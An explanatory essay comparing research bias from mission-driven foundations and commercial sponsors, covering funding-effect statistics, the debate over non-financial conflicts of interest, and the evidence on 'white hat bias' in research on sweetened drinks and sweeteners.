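# Research bias from mission-driven and philanthropic funders compared with commercial sponsors

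## How does a funder with a cause differ from a sponsor with a product?

A funding effect is a statistical association between who pays for a study and what the study concludes. Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar who runs the site Food Politics, credits the term to Sheldon Krimsky and describes it as a strong tendency for industry-funded studies to favour the sponsor's commercial interests. Researchers have looked for such effects since the 1980s, mostly in medicine and nutrition, and mostly where a company paid. Foundations, charities and advocacy groups also pay for research, and many hold firm views on what is true and what governments should do. Far fewer people have checked whether their funding also biases research.

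The word "effect" is slightly misleading. An association of this kind can arise because the funder biased the study, or because it judged correctly that what it was backing would work. It can also arise because the comparison studies lean the opposite way, which is a real possibility whenever their funders had a cause.

A commercial sponsor gains or loses money depending on what the research finds, like a drug company that pays for a trial of its own blood-pressure pill. A cause funder is a foundation, advocacy group or donor that pays for research to advance a moral, political or religious aim. For example, an animal-protection charity that commissions a study of red meat and bowel cancer has nothing to sell, but only one answer would help its campaign. A hybrid funder has both a cause and a financial stake, like a heart charity that gets most of its budget from a margarine manufacturer.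 The comparison group is the set of studies that a sponsor's studies are compared with, and papers often label it "independent" or "non-industry".

### How large the commercial effect is

Claims about foundations need a benchmark, which research on commercial sponsors provides. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which researchers group the clinical trials in an area of medicine by declared funding source and compare the outcomes. The standard summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption*.

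In one review, company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices had favourable efficacy results more often than studies with other funding (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They also had favourable overall conclusions more often (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). A risk ratio divides one proportion by another, so if 50 in every 100 studies with other funding had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 63 or 64 in every 100 company-sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. On harms, they had four papers, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether the two groups differed.

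Lundh and colleagues found that company studies did as well as the others on randomisation, concealment of who would get which treatment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding. Yet the company studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). The reviewers inferred a bias that standard risk-of-bias checks cannot explain.

The figures from food research are much bigger. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, collected 500 papers from 2014 to 2023 on meat and human health. They graded each conclusion as favourable, unfavourable or mixed before looking at the paper's industry ties. A tie could be funding, an author's affiliation or a declared conflict of interest. They found ties in 78 papers and none in 323, and could not tell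 for the other 99.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, here the odds that a paper was favourable to meat. Of the 78 papers with ties, 54 were favourable and 24 were not, so the odds were 2.25. Of the 323 papers without ties, 28 were favourable and 295 were not, so the odds were about 0.095. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of a little under 24, which the paper reports as "approximately 23". A value of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. In their abstract, Teimouri and colleagues give an odds ratio of 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8), which is adjusted for study design and quality score in the 391 papers where this was possible.

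The phrase "16 times more likely" in the abstract is a mistake, because the figure compares odds, not probabilities. Conclusions were favourable in 69% of the papers with ties and 9% of those without, so a favourable conclusion was about eight times as likely.

Eight times is still much larger than Cochrane's 1.34. Part of the gap may come from the coding. A conclusion counted as favourable to industry if it reported the absence of an expected harm, even when the study was honest and there was no harm to find. The sample also mixes trials, cohort studies and literature reviews on dozens of different questions, and the papers with ties included more experiments. Other analyses in nutrition found much smaller differences. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive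 findings than the rest.

Drug trial authors' recommendations can also differ sharply by type of funder. Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, found that authors recommended the experimental drug as treatment of choice in 16% of trials with non-profit funding and 51% of trials with for-profit funding. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.3 (2.0 to 14.4). Neither the size of the treatment effect nor the side effects seemed to account for the difference, which suggests that it came from how authors wrote up their results.

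All of these comparisons share a weakness, which is that companies and public bodies study different things. A company may also drop its weak candidates before anyone runs a large trial, so its trials could succeed more often even without bias. Researchers can address this by comparing trials within a meta-analysis, a pooled set of trials that test much the same treatment for the same condition. They calculate the treatment's odds ratio separately for the commercially funded trials and the others, then divide the first by the second. If this ratio of odds ratios is below 1, the commercial trials showed the bigger benefit.

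Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies of this type, with 2,725 trials between them. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they could not rule out no effect. The result differed by the studies' aim. Where the original researchers had asked only whether a company paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Where they had assessed the risk that the funder influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that high-risk trials exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average.

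The same group set up COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), a consortium that combines the raw data behind such studies. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials, 35% of which had no reported funding source. Their first ratio, 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), uses only the largest contributing study, about a fifth of the data, and they label it preliminary.

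COMFIT's ratio of 0.90 and the meat review's odds ratio of 16.4 can't be compared directly, because COMFIT measures how large a benefit trials report and the meat review measures how often authors reach a favourable conclusion. Still, it is fairly clear that the commercial effect looks smaller when the studies being compared are more alike. This may be because crude comparisons mostly pick up differences in subject matter. Or sponsors may exert their influence by choosing the subject matter, in which case comparing only trials of the same treatment misses much of the effect the comparison was meant to detect. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and the second matters more for foundations, whose main power is to decide what gets studied.

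### Five places to put a thumb on the scale

Either kind of funder can bias research at several stages. Odierna and colleagues, in a scheme that Teimouri and colleagues adopt, list the research question, the population, the methods, the running of the study, and publication and what follows it. The Cochrane reviewers' list, in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), covers the framing of questions, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin". Neither list includes the choice of researcher, which is a serious gap for studying foundations, since picking people is most of what a grant-maker does. Adding that choice and merging neighbouring steps gives five stages: the question, the researcher, the design, the analysis and reporting, and the publicity.

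A funder can shape a literature by choosing which questions get studied, without altering any results. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results* recounts that Fabbri examined research sponsored by Coca-Cola and Mars and concluded that it skewed the evidence towards solutions that suited the industry. A soft-drinks company, for example, would rather see research on exercise than on sugar. The animal-protection charity could do the same by paying for ten sound studies of the harms of meat and none of iron deficiency among people who give it up. Even if all ten were correct, they would leave readers with a lopsided picture.

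The meat data illustrate how the choice of researcher can matter. In 16 of the 500 papers, an author was affiliated with the meat industry, and all 16 reached a favourable conclusion. A cause funder seldom employs the author, but it can find one who already agrees with it. How much this selection matters compared with later pressure on grantees is a separate question.

Design covers the dose, the comparison treatment, the outcome and the length of follow-up. A trial with flawless randomisation and blinding can still mislead if it compares the new drug with a weak treatment, and the usual quality checks could miss this. The equivalent for a cause funder might be an evaluation of a school programme that records what pupils intend to do without following up on what they did.

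The best clue about analysis and reporting comes from the economist Tamar Oostrom. According to Drug Discovery News, she first suspected that trial design caused the sponsorship effect in drug research, but found little evidence for this when she examined the trials and their patients. Most of the effect came from publication bias. Trials with a manufacturer involved were more likely to be published when the results were positive, and this link was much weaker for other trials. When she added the unpublished trials, most of the effect disappeared. That would explain why quality checks miss it, since grading a published trial reveals nothing about unpublished ones. This mechanism doesn't require a product, so a charity that withholds a disappointing evaluation creates the same gap in the record.

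The two kinds of funder resemble each other most in how they publicize research. Teimouri and colleagues cite a 2012 study which found that spin in an abstract's conclusion was the strongest single predictor of spin in the press release. They also quote Meat and Livestock Australia, an industry body, which wants its nutrition research to "inform policy discussion on the role of Australian red meat". Almost any advocacy group could state a similar aim for its own cause.

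### Where the two kinds of funder part ways

A funder with a cause and a sponsor with a product differ most obviously in what they can lose from an unwelcome finding. A company can lose sales or a whole product, while a cause funder loses something harder to value in money, such as an argument it has used for years or the confidence of its donors. An endowed foundation can pay its bills whatever the study finds, which is a reason to expect less bias. But a cause funder does not necessarily have less at stake than a company. An organisation that exists to ban a substance loses its purpose if the substance turns out to be harmless, whereas a company may have other products to sell.

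The funders also differ in how precise an answer they want. A drug company wants trials to show that its pill works. When a product is already suspected of harm, a finding of no effect can be enough for its producer, as a 2025 review of 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and heart risk suggests. According to Nestle, who summarises the review, 79.3% of the trials with funding ties to the meat industry reported neutral results, 20.7% reported favourable ones, and none reported unfavourable ones. Among the independently funded trials, 73.3% were unfavourable and the rest neutral.

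A charity that campaigns against meat wants a particular result as clearly as a company with a product does, but not every cause is like this. A foundation that wants fewer poor children may not care whether cash grants or school meals work better. If it leans at all, it probably leans towards believing that the problem is large and that something can fix it. Researchers can sort 500 papers into favourable and unfavourable to meat. It is much less clear how they would sort papers on poverty by what such a foundation hoped to hear, and without a way to do that, they can't measure the bias.

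Rival drug companies pay for trials of competing products, so a reader can compare one interested party's study with another's. Donors also fund both sides of the debates over guns and abortion. But many causes, such as fighting malaria, have no opposing funders, and a funder whose aim everyone supports may be the only one in its field with substantial money. Even if its goal is beyond dispute, its estimates of how bad the problem is, or of which remedy works, may be badly wrong, with no other funder paying for research that could show this.

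Readers also treat the two kinds of funding differently. They discount company funding when they notice it, but it can be hard to notice. Of the 63 papers in the meat review that declared industry funding, only 33 also declared a conflict of interest. The industry ties were all to trade associations rather than to individual companies such as Tyson Foods or JBS. Teimouri and colleagues point out that these associations let large firms promote their interests without appearing directly responsible.

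Studies of funding bias often don't treat money from a funder with a cause as a possible source of bias. The meat review's "nonindustry" category groups philanthropies, non-profit organisations and independent foundations with universities and government agencies, and Als-Nielsen and colleagues used trials with non-profit funding as their baseline. Both choices make sense for detecting bias from companies, but they make any bias from cause funders part of the baseline. A charity's overly negative study of meat would then make the industry's studies look more biased. Correcting for this would require funders and authors to declare their commitments as well as their payments, and researchers have yet to agree on whether a commitment is a conflict of interest. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, by Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), reviews that question.

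## Does a moral or political commitment count as a conflict of interest?

Many writers on this question start from a definition by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. It says that a conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will distort professional judgement about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is a valid answer. A conflict can exist even if the secondary interest never affects the researcher's judgement, and whether one exists depends on the task. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues give the example of an orthopaedic surgeon who owns shares in a hip implant maker. The surgeon has a conflict when writing a guideline on hip arthritis but not when reviewing a paper on diabetic foot ulcers.

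The definition doesn't limit secondary interests to money, so a moral or political commitment could qualify. The question matters because institutions may require a researcher with a conflict to disclose it, step aside from a decision or turn down a grant.

### The case for a narrow term

Bero and Grundy (2016) make the best-known argument against counting commitments as conflicts of interest, in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. They argue that every researcher has beliefs, training, loyalties and ambitions, which make researchers who they are. These interests also help science, because someone has to care about an idea long enough for others to test it. If they all counted as conflicts, every researcher would have a conflict, and institutions would conclude that they could do nothing about it. In *Influences on evidence*, Bero (2018) adds that all researchers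 have interests, but conflicts of interest are spread unevenly among them.

Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for distinguishing conflicts of interest from other interests. First, a person can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict. An investigator can sell shares in a company but can't shed the habits of thought that came with a degree in epidemiology. If the only remedy is to exclude the person, they say, the interest is part of that person's role or identity and is not a conflict. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction, as industry sponsorship does when it favours the sponsor. The desire for fame doesn't, since scientists have become equally famous for defending and for denying climate change. Third, a conflict can have a wider reach. One scientist's beliefs affect that scientist's work, but a sponsor can influence many researchers in the same direction at once.

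Under these rules, a conflict of interest need not involve money. Bero and Grundy count some personal relationships as conflicts, because people predictably favour their friends and because an institution can rearrange duties so that, for example, nobody supervises a spouse. But they classify the advocacy positions of researchers, and of the organisations they belong to, as interests rather than conflicts.

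Goldberg takes a less absolute position in *Financial Conflicts of Interest are of Higher Ethical Priority than “Intellectual” Conflicts of Interest* (2020). He accepts that attachment to an idea can create a conflict of interest and cause plenty of cognitive bias. But he thinks the important distinction is between motives that arise from relationships and motives that don't, and he gives priority to relationships in which health professionals gain financially from industry.

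There is also a political worry that companies will use a wider definition against their critics. Bero and Grundy describe a Scottish case from 2005, *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, in which a lifelong smoker sued the company. The judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which had excluded some experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug or device. This is good evidence that officials have applied the idea unfairly, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong, because a rule that excluded enthusiasts as well as sceptics would not have had the same result.

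### The case for a wide one

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reject the distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts altogether. They argue that people respond to non-financial incentives, including the wish to return a favour and to avoid disapproval, as strongly as to money. The two kinds of incentive also occur together. A drug company that recruits a prominent doctor to speak for it offers both a fee and recognition as an expert, and both affect what the doctor does.

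Wiersma and colleagues also answer the objection that people can't simply give up their beliefs. A person can still declare a belief, and a committee can then discuss it or limit that member's vote. Someone deciding whether to subsidise a medicine, for instance, should say if they have the disease it treats. Marc Rodwin, a professor of health law, argued against them in a debate, saying that many of these interests are an unavoidable part of life. That is true, but it is an objection only to policies that try to eliminate such interests.

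Wiersma and colleagues are less convincing on harm. Their main examples are the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity, and the limits on US public funding for stem cell research that resulted from Christian views of the embryo. Tuskegee was an atrocity against its participants, but the example doesn't show that curiosity biased the findings. The stem cell case is about legislators deciding what to fund, but it does count against the claim that beliefs have only a local effect, because a shared religious belief closed off a line of research in much of a country. Wiersma and colleagues say that such beliefs have arguably shaped policy more than any single industry could.

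The editors of *PLoS Medicine* had made a similar case earlier, in *Making Sense of Non-Financial Competing Interests* (2008). They suggested that private interests are "perhaps even more potent" than financial ones, because rivalries, friendships and convictions drive careers. Their example was a reviewer who belongs to a religious group opposed to fetal cell research and finds methodological faults in a paper that used fetal cells. They admitted that private interests lacked the kind of evidence base that existed for financial interests. That is still largely true. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues describe the evidence on impact as a small number of observational studies of mixed quality, whose results other researchers have rarely replicated.

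Most publications on the question accept the wide definition, but that doesn't settle it. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) covered 206 publications and found that 198 (96%) treated competing non-financial interests as conflicts, while seven did not and one took no position. Of the 198, 150 thought the conflicts needed managing. But almost half of the 206 were editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and all 43 quantitative papers dealt with journals' policies or with compliance. The reviewers acknowledge that their search also favoured the wide definition, because people who think beliefs aren't conflicts of interest have less reason to write about them under that name. A separate review by Wiersma's group reached similar conclusions, and the group listed its own history of arguing for them as a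 limitation.

The two camps are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Bero and Grundy still want institutions to take beliefs into account. They propose that prospective members of a grant panel write a statement about their background and how it might affect their decisions, and that the organisers then choose people with contrasting opinions. Wiersma and colleagues would also have panel members state their views. The camps disagree mainly about whether a belief should ever be grounds for removing someone, and about what to call such beliefs.

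### A foundation's grant under the narrow test

Bero and Grundy contrasted companies with the private beliefs of scientists, and Wiersma and colleagues wrote about individuals, churches and governments, so neither side dealt mainly with large foundations that have a cause. Such a foundation has both a belief and money to give to people who may or may not share it.

Suppose a foundation is convinced that a common pesticide harms children, and it pays for half of the research on the question. A toxicologist can decline the foundation's grant, though she can't discard her training. Some of her colleagues take the money and others don't, so the interest is unevenly spread. If the foundation's conviction affects the work it pays for, it should push all its grantees towards finding harm. By Bero and Grundy's criteria, the grant looks much more like company sponsorship than like a private belief.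 It also counts as a relationship under Goldberg's distinction, although he drew that distinction with commercial industry in mind.

A foundation's belief about pesticides is an interest of the kind that everyone has. But when the foundation pays a toxicologist, she enters a financial relationship with a funder that hopes for a particular answer. She then has a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, and it makes little difference whether the funder's hope comes from profit or principle.

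The same reasoning suggests that Bero and Grundy were wrong to list an organisation's advocacy positions as an interest rather than a conflict of interest, at least for people who work for the organisation or hold office in it. Those people can resign, the direction of any bias is easy to predict, and one organisation can influence many researchers. Bauer and colleagues describe a recent example. Sage, an academic publisher, retracted three articles on abortion whose lead author and several co-authors had ties to anti-abortion organisations but had declared no conflict of interest. The affiliations were only part of the reason for the retractions, because reviewers who re-examined the articles also found errors in the analysis and misleading presentation of the data.

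This reasoning may fail because it assumes that the foundation wants a particular answer, which not every cause requires. Bero and Grundy's claim about consistent direction also rests on comparisons of industry-funded research with other research, and those comparisons don't automatically apply to foundations.

Testing whether a researcher can remove the interest also gives a strange result when one funder dominates a field. If the pesticide foundation paid for nearly all the research, a toxicologist who declined its money might have to change subject. That begins to look like exclusion, which Bero and Grundy treat as a sign that an interest is *not* a conflict. Taken literally, their test would make a funder's money less of a conflict as its share of the field's funding grew. It seems better to read the test as meant for individuals who have alternatives.

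Returning a grant may not remove the bias. An investigator who sells her shares no longer profits from a favourable result, but if a foundation chose a toxicologist because she already believed that a pesticide was harmful, she will still believe it without the grant. The grant still matters because it lets her publish ten papers when she might otherwise have published two, while a sceptical colleague publishes none. In that case, the bias is in the literature as a whole, and a declaration on each paper would do little to correct it.

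Finally, the argument could be too broad. Governments have aims too, and a health department that has spent years campaigning against smoking has an obvious interest in whether the campaign worked. The PLoS Medicine editors asked whether a government employee can report on her own department's research any more objectively than a company employee can. If every funder with a mission creates a conflict, the term again covers nearly everyone, which was Bero and Grundy's original complaint. The best reply is probably that conflicts come in degrees. A funder creates a more serious one when it has publicly committed itself to an answer, when the study bears directly on that answer, and when it pays for a large share of the field. A pesticide manufacturer could still use these criteria to attack the foundation's grantees, but its own studies would also score badly on them.

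### What journals and review bodies require

Some journals and editors' groups have changed their position on whether authors should declare non-financial interests. According to the PLoS Medicine editors, the *BMJ* tried to require it but gave up because people disputed the definitions and the policy proved unworkable. In 2008, *JAMA*, *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not require such declarations. The World Association of Medical Editors had just decided to keep its policy focused on money because its members found non-financial interests too vague a category. By the time of Bauer and colleagues' review, the association was one of the bodies whose guidelines covered non-financial conflicts, though nobody enforces those guidelines.

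About half of medical journals require authors to disclose non-financial interests, according to studies from 2016 to 2021 cited by Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues. Many journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has 12 items on financial interests and one catch-all item for "other financial or non-financial interests". In a sample of 200 clinical trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed non-financial ones.

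Few disclosure policies mention advocacy. In one set of 54, only five (9%) mentioned advocacy groups or institutional advocacy, while 29 (54%) mentioned personal relationships, eight (15%) religious views and eight political views. Yet an advocacy role is usually public already, and it is a better guide than religion to what a person hopes to find. Bero cites a review of herpes infection after Jewish ritual circumcision in which the authors disclosed their religious affiliations and their own and their sons' circumcisions, but not their views on the practice. Contributors to a Danish debate on circumcision proposed a more sensible rule, under which authors would disclose their position on the issue but not their religion.

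Some organisations' rules cover more than financial interests. PLOS's *Competing Interests* policy requires editors to consider all competing interests and ensure that published articles declare the relevant ones. In *An Unbiased Scientific Record Should Be Everyone's Agenda* (2009), the PLoS Medicine editors singled out a study by an advocacy organisation whose political position the results might strengthen, and called it tricky to manage. To manage one kind of intellectual interest, Cochrane bars review authors who also wrote an eligible study from deciding whether to include it, extracting its data or grading its quality, but lets them do the rest of the review. By contrast, the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the guidelines of the UK's General Medical Council address only financial conflicts, according to *Beyond Money*, a paper on conscientious objection in medicine.

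Even where a body recognises both financial and non-financial interests, a foundation's grant can fall outside its definitions of each. For example, *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) Clinical Guidelines Programme* sets out NICE's definitions. Non-financial interests included expressing a clear public opinion on the matter under review and holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in it. NICE defined financial interests largely in terms of a product and its manufacturer or owner. A guideline author whose department depends on grants from an anti-pesticide foundation, but who holds no office there and has never voiced an opinion, doesn't clearly meet either definition.

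*Reporting animal research*, the document that explains the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal experiments, counts any funding from "an organisation with an interest in the outcome of the work" as a financial interest. That would cover funding from a foundation as well as from a drug company, provided that authors take "interest" to include a commitment to a cause.

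## What is white hat bias, and how strong is the evidence for it?

White hat bias is the distortion of research information to serve ends that people see as righteous. Mark Cope and David Allison, obesity researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, named it after the white hats that heroes tended to wear in Hollywood Westerns. In *White hat bias* (2010), they guessed that righteous zeal and indignation towards parts of industry might drive it. If the bias is common, it accounts for some of the gap between industry research and "independent" research.

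Cope and Allison looked at how scientists described other people's results, and then at which results reached publication.

### How scientists cited two trials of sweetened drinks

Cope and Allison began with two trials of cutting down on sweetened drinks, by James and colleagues (2004) and Ebbeling and colleagues (2006). Each trial reported both statistically significant and non-significant results on weight, so later papers could cite whichever results their writers preferred. Both trials also had enough citations to analyze, with 165 papers citing James and 41 citing Ebbeling.

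Cope and Allison read these papers and judged whether each one described the weight results accurately, overstated the evidence that drinking less helped, or understated it. Some of the overstatements were plain factual errors. A trial can find that fewer participants count as overweight without finding that average body mass index (BMI) fell, and some authors claimed an effect on a continuous measure like BMI when the trial had found no significant one. The economist Jayson Lusk quotes the results in *Do Scientists Mislead?*:

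| | Papers citing James | Papers citing Ebbeling |
|---|---|---|
| Total found | 165 | 41 |
| Overstated the evidence | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Understated it | 3.5% (4 papers) | none |
| Described it accurately | 12.7% | 33% |

The percentages can't all be shares of the totals in the first row, because four papers are 3.5% of about 115 and no whole number of papers is 66.7% of 41. Cope and Allison probably left out papers that mentioned a trial without describing its weight results. If the base for the James trial is 115, about 97 papers overstated its results and four understated them. But the three percentages for James add up to 100.5%, so one of them may have a different base.

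The strongest part of the paper is the imbalance between overstatement and understatement. Careless authors should make mistakes in both directions, so Cope and Allison tested whether the two errors were equally common. Roughly 97 papers erred in one direction and four in the other, and chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference.

But a lopsided set of errors doesn't show why people made them. An author might overstate a trial because she dislikes soft-drinks companies, or because she read only the abstract, copied another paper's description, or wanted to make her own study of sweetened drinks sound worthwhile. Researchers in any field may also prefer to cite positive results. To separate these explanations, Cope and Allison would have needed a similar count for a trial with equally mixed results on a subject that nobody feels strongly about. Lusk takes the paper as evidence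 that scientists generally distort each other's findings, but two trials of one kind of drink are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Another weakness is that Cope and Allison classified the papers themselves. They settled disagreements over the James citations by discussion, while Allison scored the Ebbeling citations and Cope checked them. Telling a loose summary from a misleading one takes judgement, and both coders knew what they were looking for.

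FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009), a trade-press report on the paper, shows how easily such errors happen. It stated that neither trial reported a statistically significant relationship between weight and soft drinks. Cope and Allison had picked the two trials because their results were mixed, so this understates the findings. Haste would explain the error as well as any motive.

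### Which studies went unpublished

The second analysis looked for publication bias in research on sweetened drinks and on breastfeeding, which many researchers believe protects children against obesity. The usual test compares small studies with large ones. Small studies' results vary more by chance, so if all of them were published, their estimates would fall on both sides of the large studies' estimates. If the small studies mostly show bigger effects, those that found smaller effects probably went unpublished.

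The American Beverage Association's *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles* reports that studies of sweetened drinks and of breastfeeding were more likely to be published if their findings were statistically significant. Researchers were less likely to publish a drinks study if it showed no harm. Cope and Allison concluded that their field had "demonized" sweetened drinks and "sanctified" breastfeeding.

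This bias in the drinks literature reportedly occurs only in research without industry funding, which matters for comparing funders. The missing studies would be null results from researchers without company funding, whereas in Oostrom's work on drug trials they were mainly manufacturers' unsuccessful trials of their own drugs.

Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the companies' researchers were more honest. A study that finds no link between soft drinks and weight disappoints most scientists, and journals may not want it, but a soft-drinks company has a strong reason to want it published. Both groups could be publishing what they find useful. Cope and Allison's analyses measured how a field cites and publishes, whoever was paying. Research without industry funding also includes work paid for by governments and universities, so neither analysis isolates the influence of a foundation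 or an advocacy group.

### Who made the charge, and who liked it

Cope and Allison had industry ties. FoodNavigator quotes their declaration, which lists "grants, honoraria, donations and consulting fees" from food, drink, supplement and drug companies, among others. Some of these funders had interests in sweetened drinks or breastfeeding. Cope had also just accepted a job with Solae, which makes soy ingredients. Allison said that none of his industry contacts had prompted the research, and the US National Institutes of Health supported it. Still, both conclusions were convenient for companies, since soft drink makers benefit from doubts about the first literature and infant formula makers from doubts about the second.

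The American Beverage Association, the trade body for soft-drinks makers, promptly publicised the paper. Its senior vice president for science policy, Maureen Storey, called it a "red flag" for public health. In another post, *Are some studies on nutrition by researchers wrongly biased against some foods*, the association claimed to have seen the same bias in earlier dietary recommendations. The industry's publicity doesn't make the citation counts wrong, and anyone can check them by reading the same papers, though the guess about zeal can't be checked that way.

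Henry Herrera, who ran a research and education centre in Rochester, New York, made a more specific complaint in a reader's letter, printed in FoodNavigator's *Distortion in obesity research* (2009). Cope and Allison had also given anecdotal examples of misleading press releases, including one about a policy brief from two Californian health centres. Herrera replied that the release and the brief had limited their findings to California, so Cope and Allison had misdescribed them. He proposed the name "Gray Hat Bias" for this kind of distortion, though he agreed with them that authors must represent research fairly and fully. He did not dispute their citation counts.

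### Reviews with and without industry ties

If white hat bias explained most of the gap between industry and independent research, the independent research should be the side that is wrong about sweetened drinks. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) provides the best-known evidence on the gap, drawn from 17 systematic reviews of sweetened drinks and weight gain. Two researchers who didn't know who had funded the reviews extracted 18 conclusions from them, because one review had reached different conclusions for adults and children.

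Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food-industry conflicts of interest found no clear link between sugary drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the twelve from reviews without such conflicts. Reviews with conflicts were therefore five times as likely to find no clear link (risk ratio 5.00, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34). The one review with conflicts that supported drinking less had ties to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which had no obvious reason to defend sugar.

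Two of the reviews reached different conclusions from similar estimates. In 2008, Forshee and colleagues, who had ties to the American Beverage Association, estimated that each extra serving of sugary drinks was associated with a rise of 0.03 in children's BMI (interval −0.01 to 0.07), and they called the association near zero. In 2013, Malik and colleagues, who had no industry ties, estimated a rise of 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) and concluded that the drinks promote weight gain. The two intervals overlap for more than half their length, and much of the disagreement comes from how each team described a small number. Malik and colleagues' conclusion was still reasonable, because they had more studies and their evidence on adults also supported it.

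Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent reviewers might be the biased ones, through prejudice or unpublished studies, but thought this less likely. They argued that a food company wants to sell food, whereas a researcher wants knowledge or, at worst, a career. That assumes the point in dispute, because a researcher may also want a tax on soft drinks. Their better argument was that the newest evidence, including the two largest and best trials in children, supported a link. Large trials leave less room for selective reading than many small observational studies.

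Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues (2018), in *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research*, tried to determine whether white hat bias or industry bias was stronger. Raters graded the conclusions of 133 articles on the drinks' health effects without seeing who had written or paid for them. The articles dated from 2001 to 2013, when the field moved from uncertainty to consensus. At least qualified evidence of harm was reported in 82% of independent articles, compared with 7% of industry-related ones. The odds of a weak or null conclusion were 57.30 times as high for industry-related articles (7.12 to 461.56). Since the later consensus was that the drinks are harmful, the researchers inferred that industry bias had predominated.

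The odds ratio of 57 makes the difference look larger than it is. The published figures are consistent with 13 of 14 industry-related articles (93%) reaching weak or null conclusions, compared with 22 of 119 independent ones (18%). On those counts, industry-related articles were about five times as likely to reach such conclusions, which matches the result from Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues.

Using the consensus as the standard is also a problem, because any white hat bias in the independent literature would also have shaped a consensus built on it. Litman and colleagues accepted that they could not rule out white hat bias in individual independent studies. Cara Ebbeling, one of Litman's coauthors, rated conclusions for the new study and had led one of the two trials that Cope and Allison used. The paper's introduction lists what appears to be that same trial among the studies that first linked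 the drinks to obesity or diabetes. It doesn't mention the trial's mixed results, an omission of the kind Cope and Allison had complained about.

The strongest criticism of the idea of white hat bias relies on this study. In *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review research on commercial products and health, Petticrew, Glover and colleagues (2023) call the charge "considerably over-stated". They argue that industry bias overwhelms any such effect, citing the odds ratio of 57.30. But that ratio measures the gap between two groups of articles, not how much each group contributed to it. Petticrew and colleagues also describe the charge as a claim that expert knowledge leads people to overstate findings, whereas Cope and Allison blamed moral feeling, which a person can have without expertise.

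*Are All Conflicts Alike?*, a commentary by Litman's group on their own study, warns that treating personal views like financial conflicts may make the financial ones seem normal, a political worry close to Bero and Grundy's. The beverage association's enthusiasm suggests that the worry is fair, but it has no bearing on whether scientists misreported the James trial.

Another analysis, led by Dean Schillinger, can be read as evidence of bias on either side. Scientific American reports that Schillinger's team found 26 studies with no link between sweetened drinks and obesity or diabetes, all funded by industry, and 34 studies that did find a link, only one of them funded by industry. The most obvious explanation is that companies paid for null results, but independent researchers may also have left null results unpublished. All 33 studies without industry funding found a link, yet if the true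 effect is modest, a few honest studies should miss it by chance. Either the independent studies had unusually high statistical power or some of their null results never appeared.

### Sweeteners and remdesivir

In *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* (2022), David Mela makes a similar charge about research on aspartame, sucralose, stevia and other sugar substitutes. He lists himself as an independent researcher and previously worked for the food company Unilever. He presents the article as a perspective and admits that it is partly meant to provoke.

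Mela argues that scientists keep proposing mechanisms by which sweeteners could cause harms that trials in humans don't show. He says every recent systematic review of randomised trials has found neutral or beneficial effects on outcomes such as appetite, weight and blood sugar. One team registered a trial under a title stating that sweeteners "induce metabolic dysregulation", but the trial found no such effect. Mela also criticises a review for the World Health Organization that excluded the largest trials of real products because the sweetener wasn't identified. The review's registered protocol didn't include this rule.

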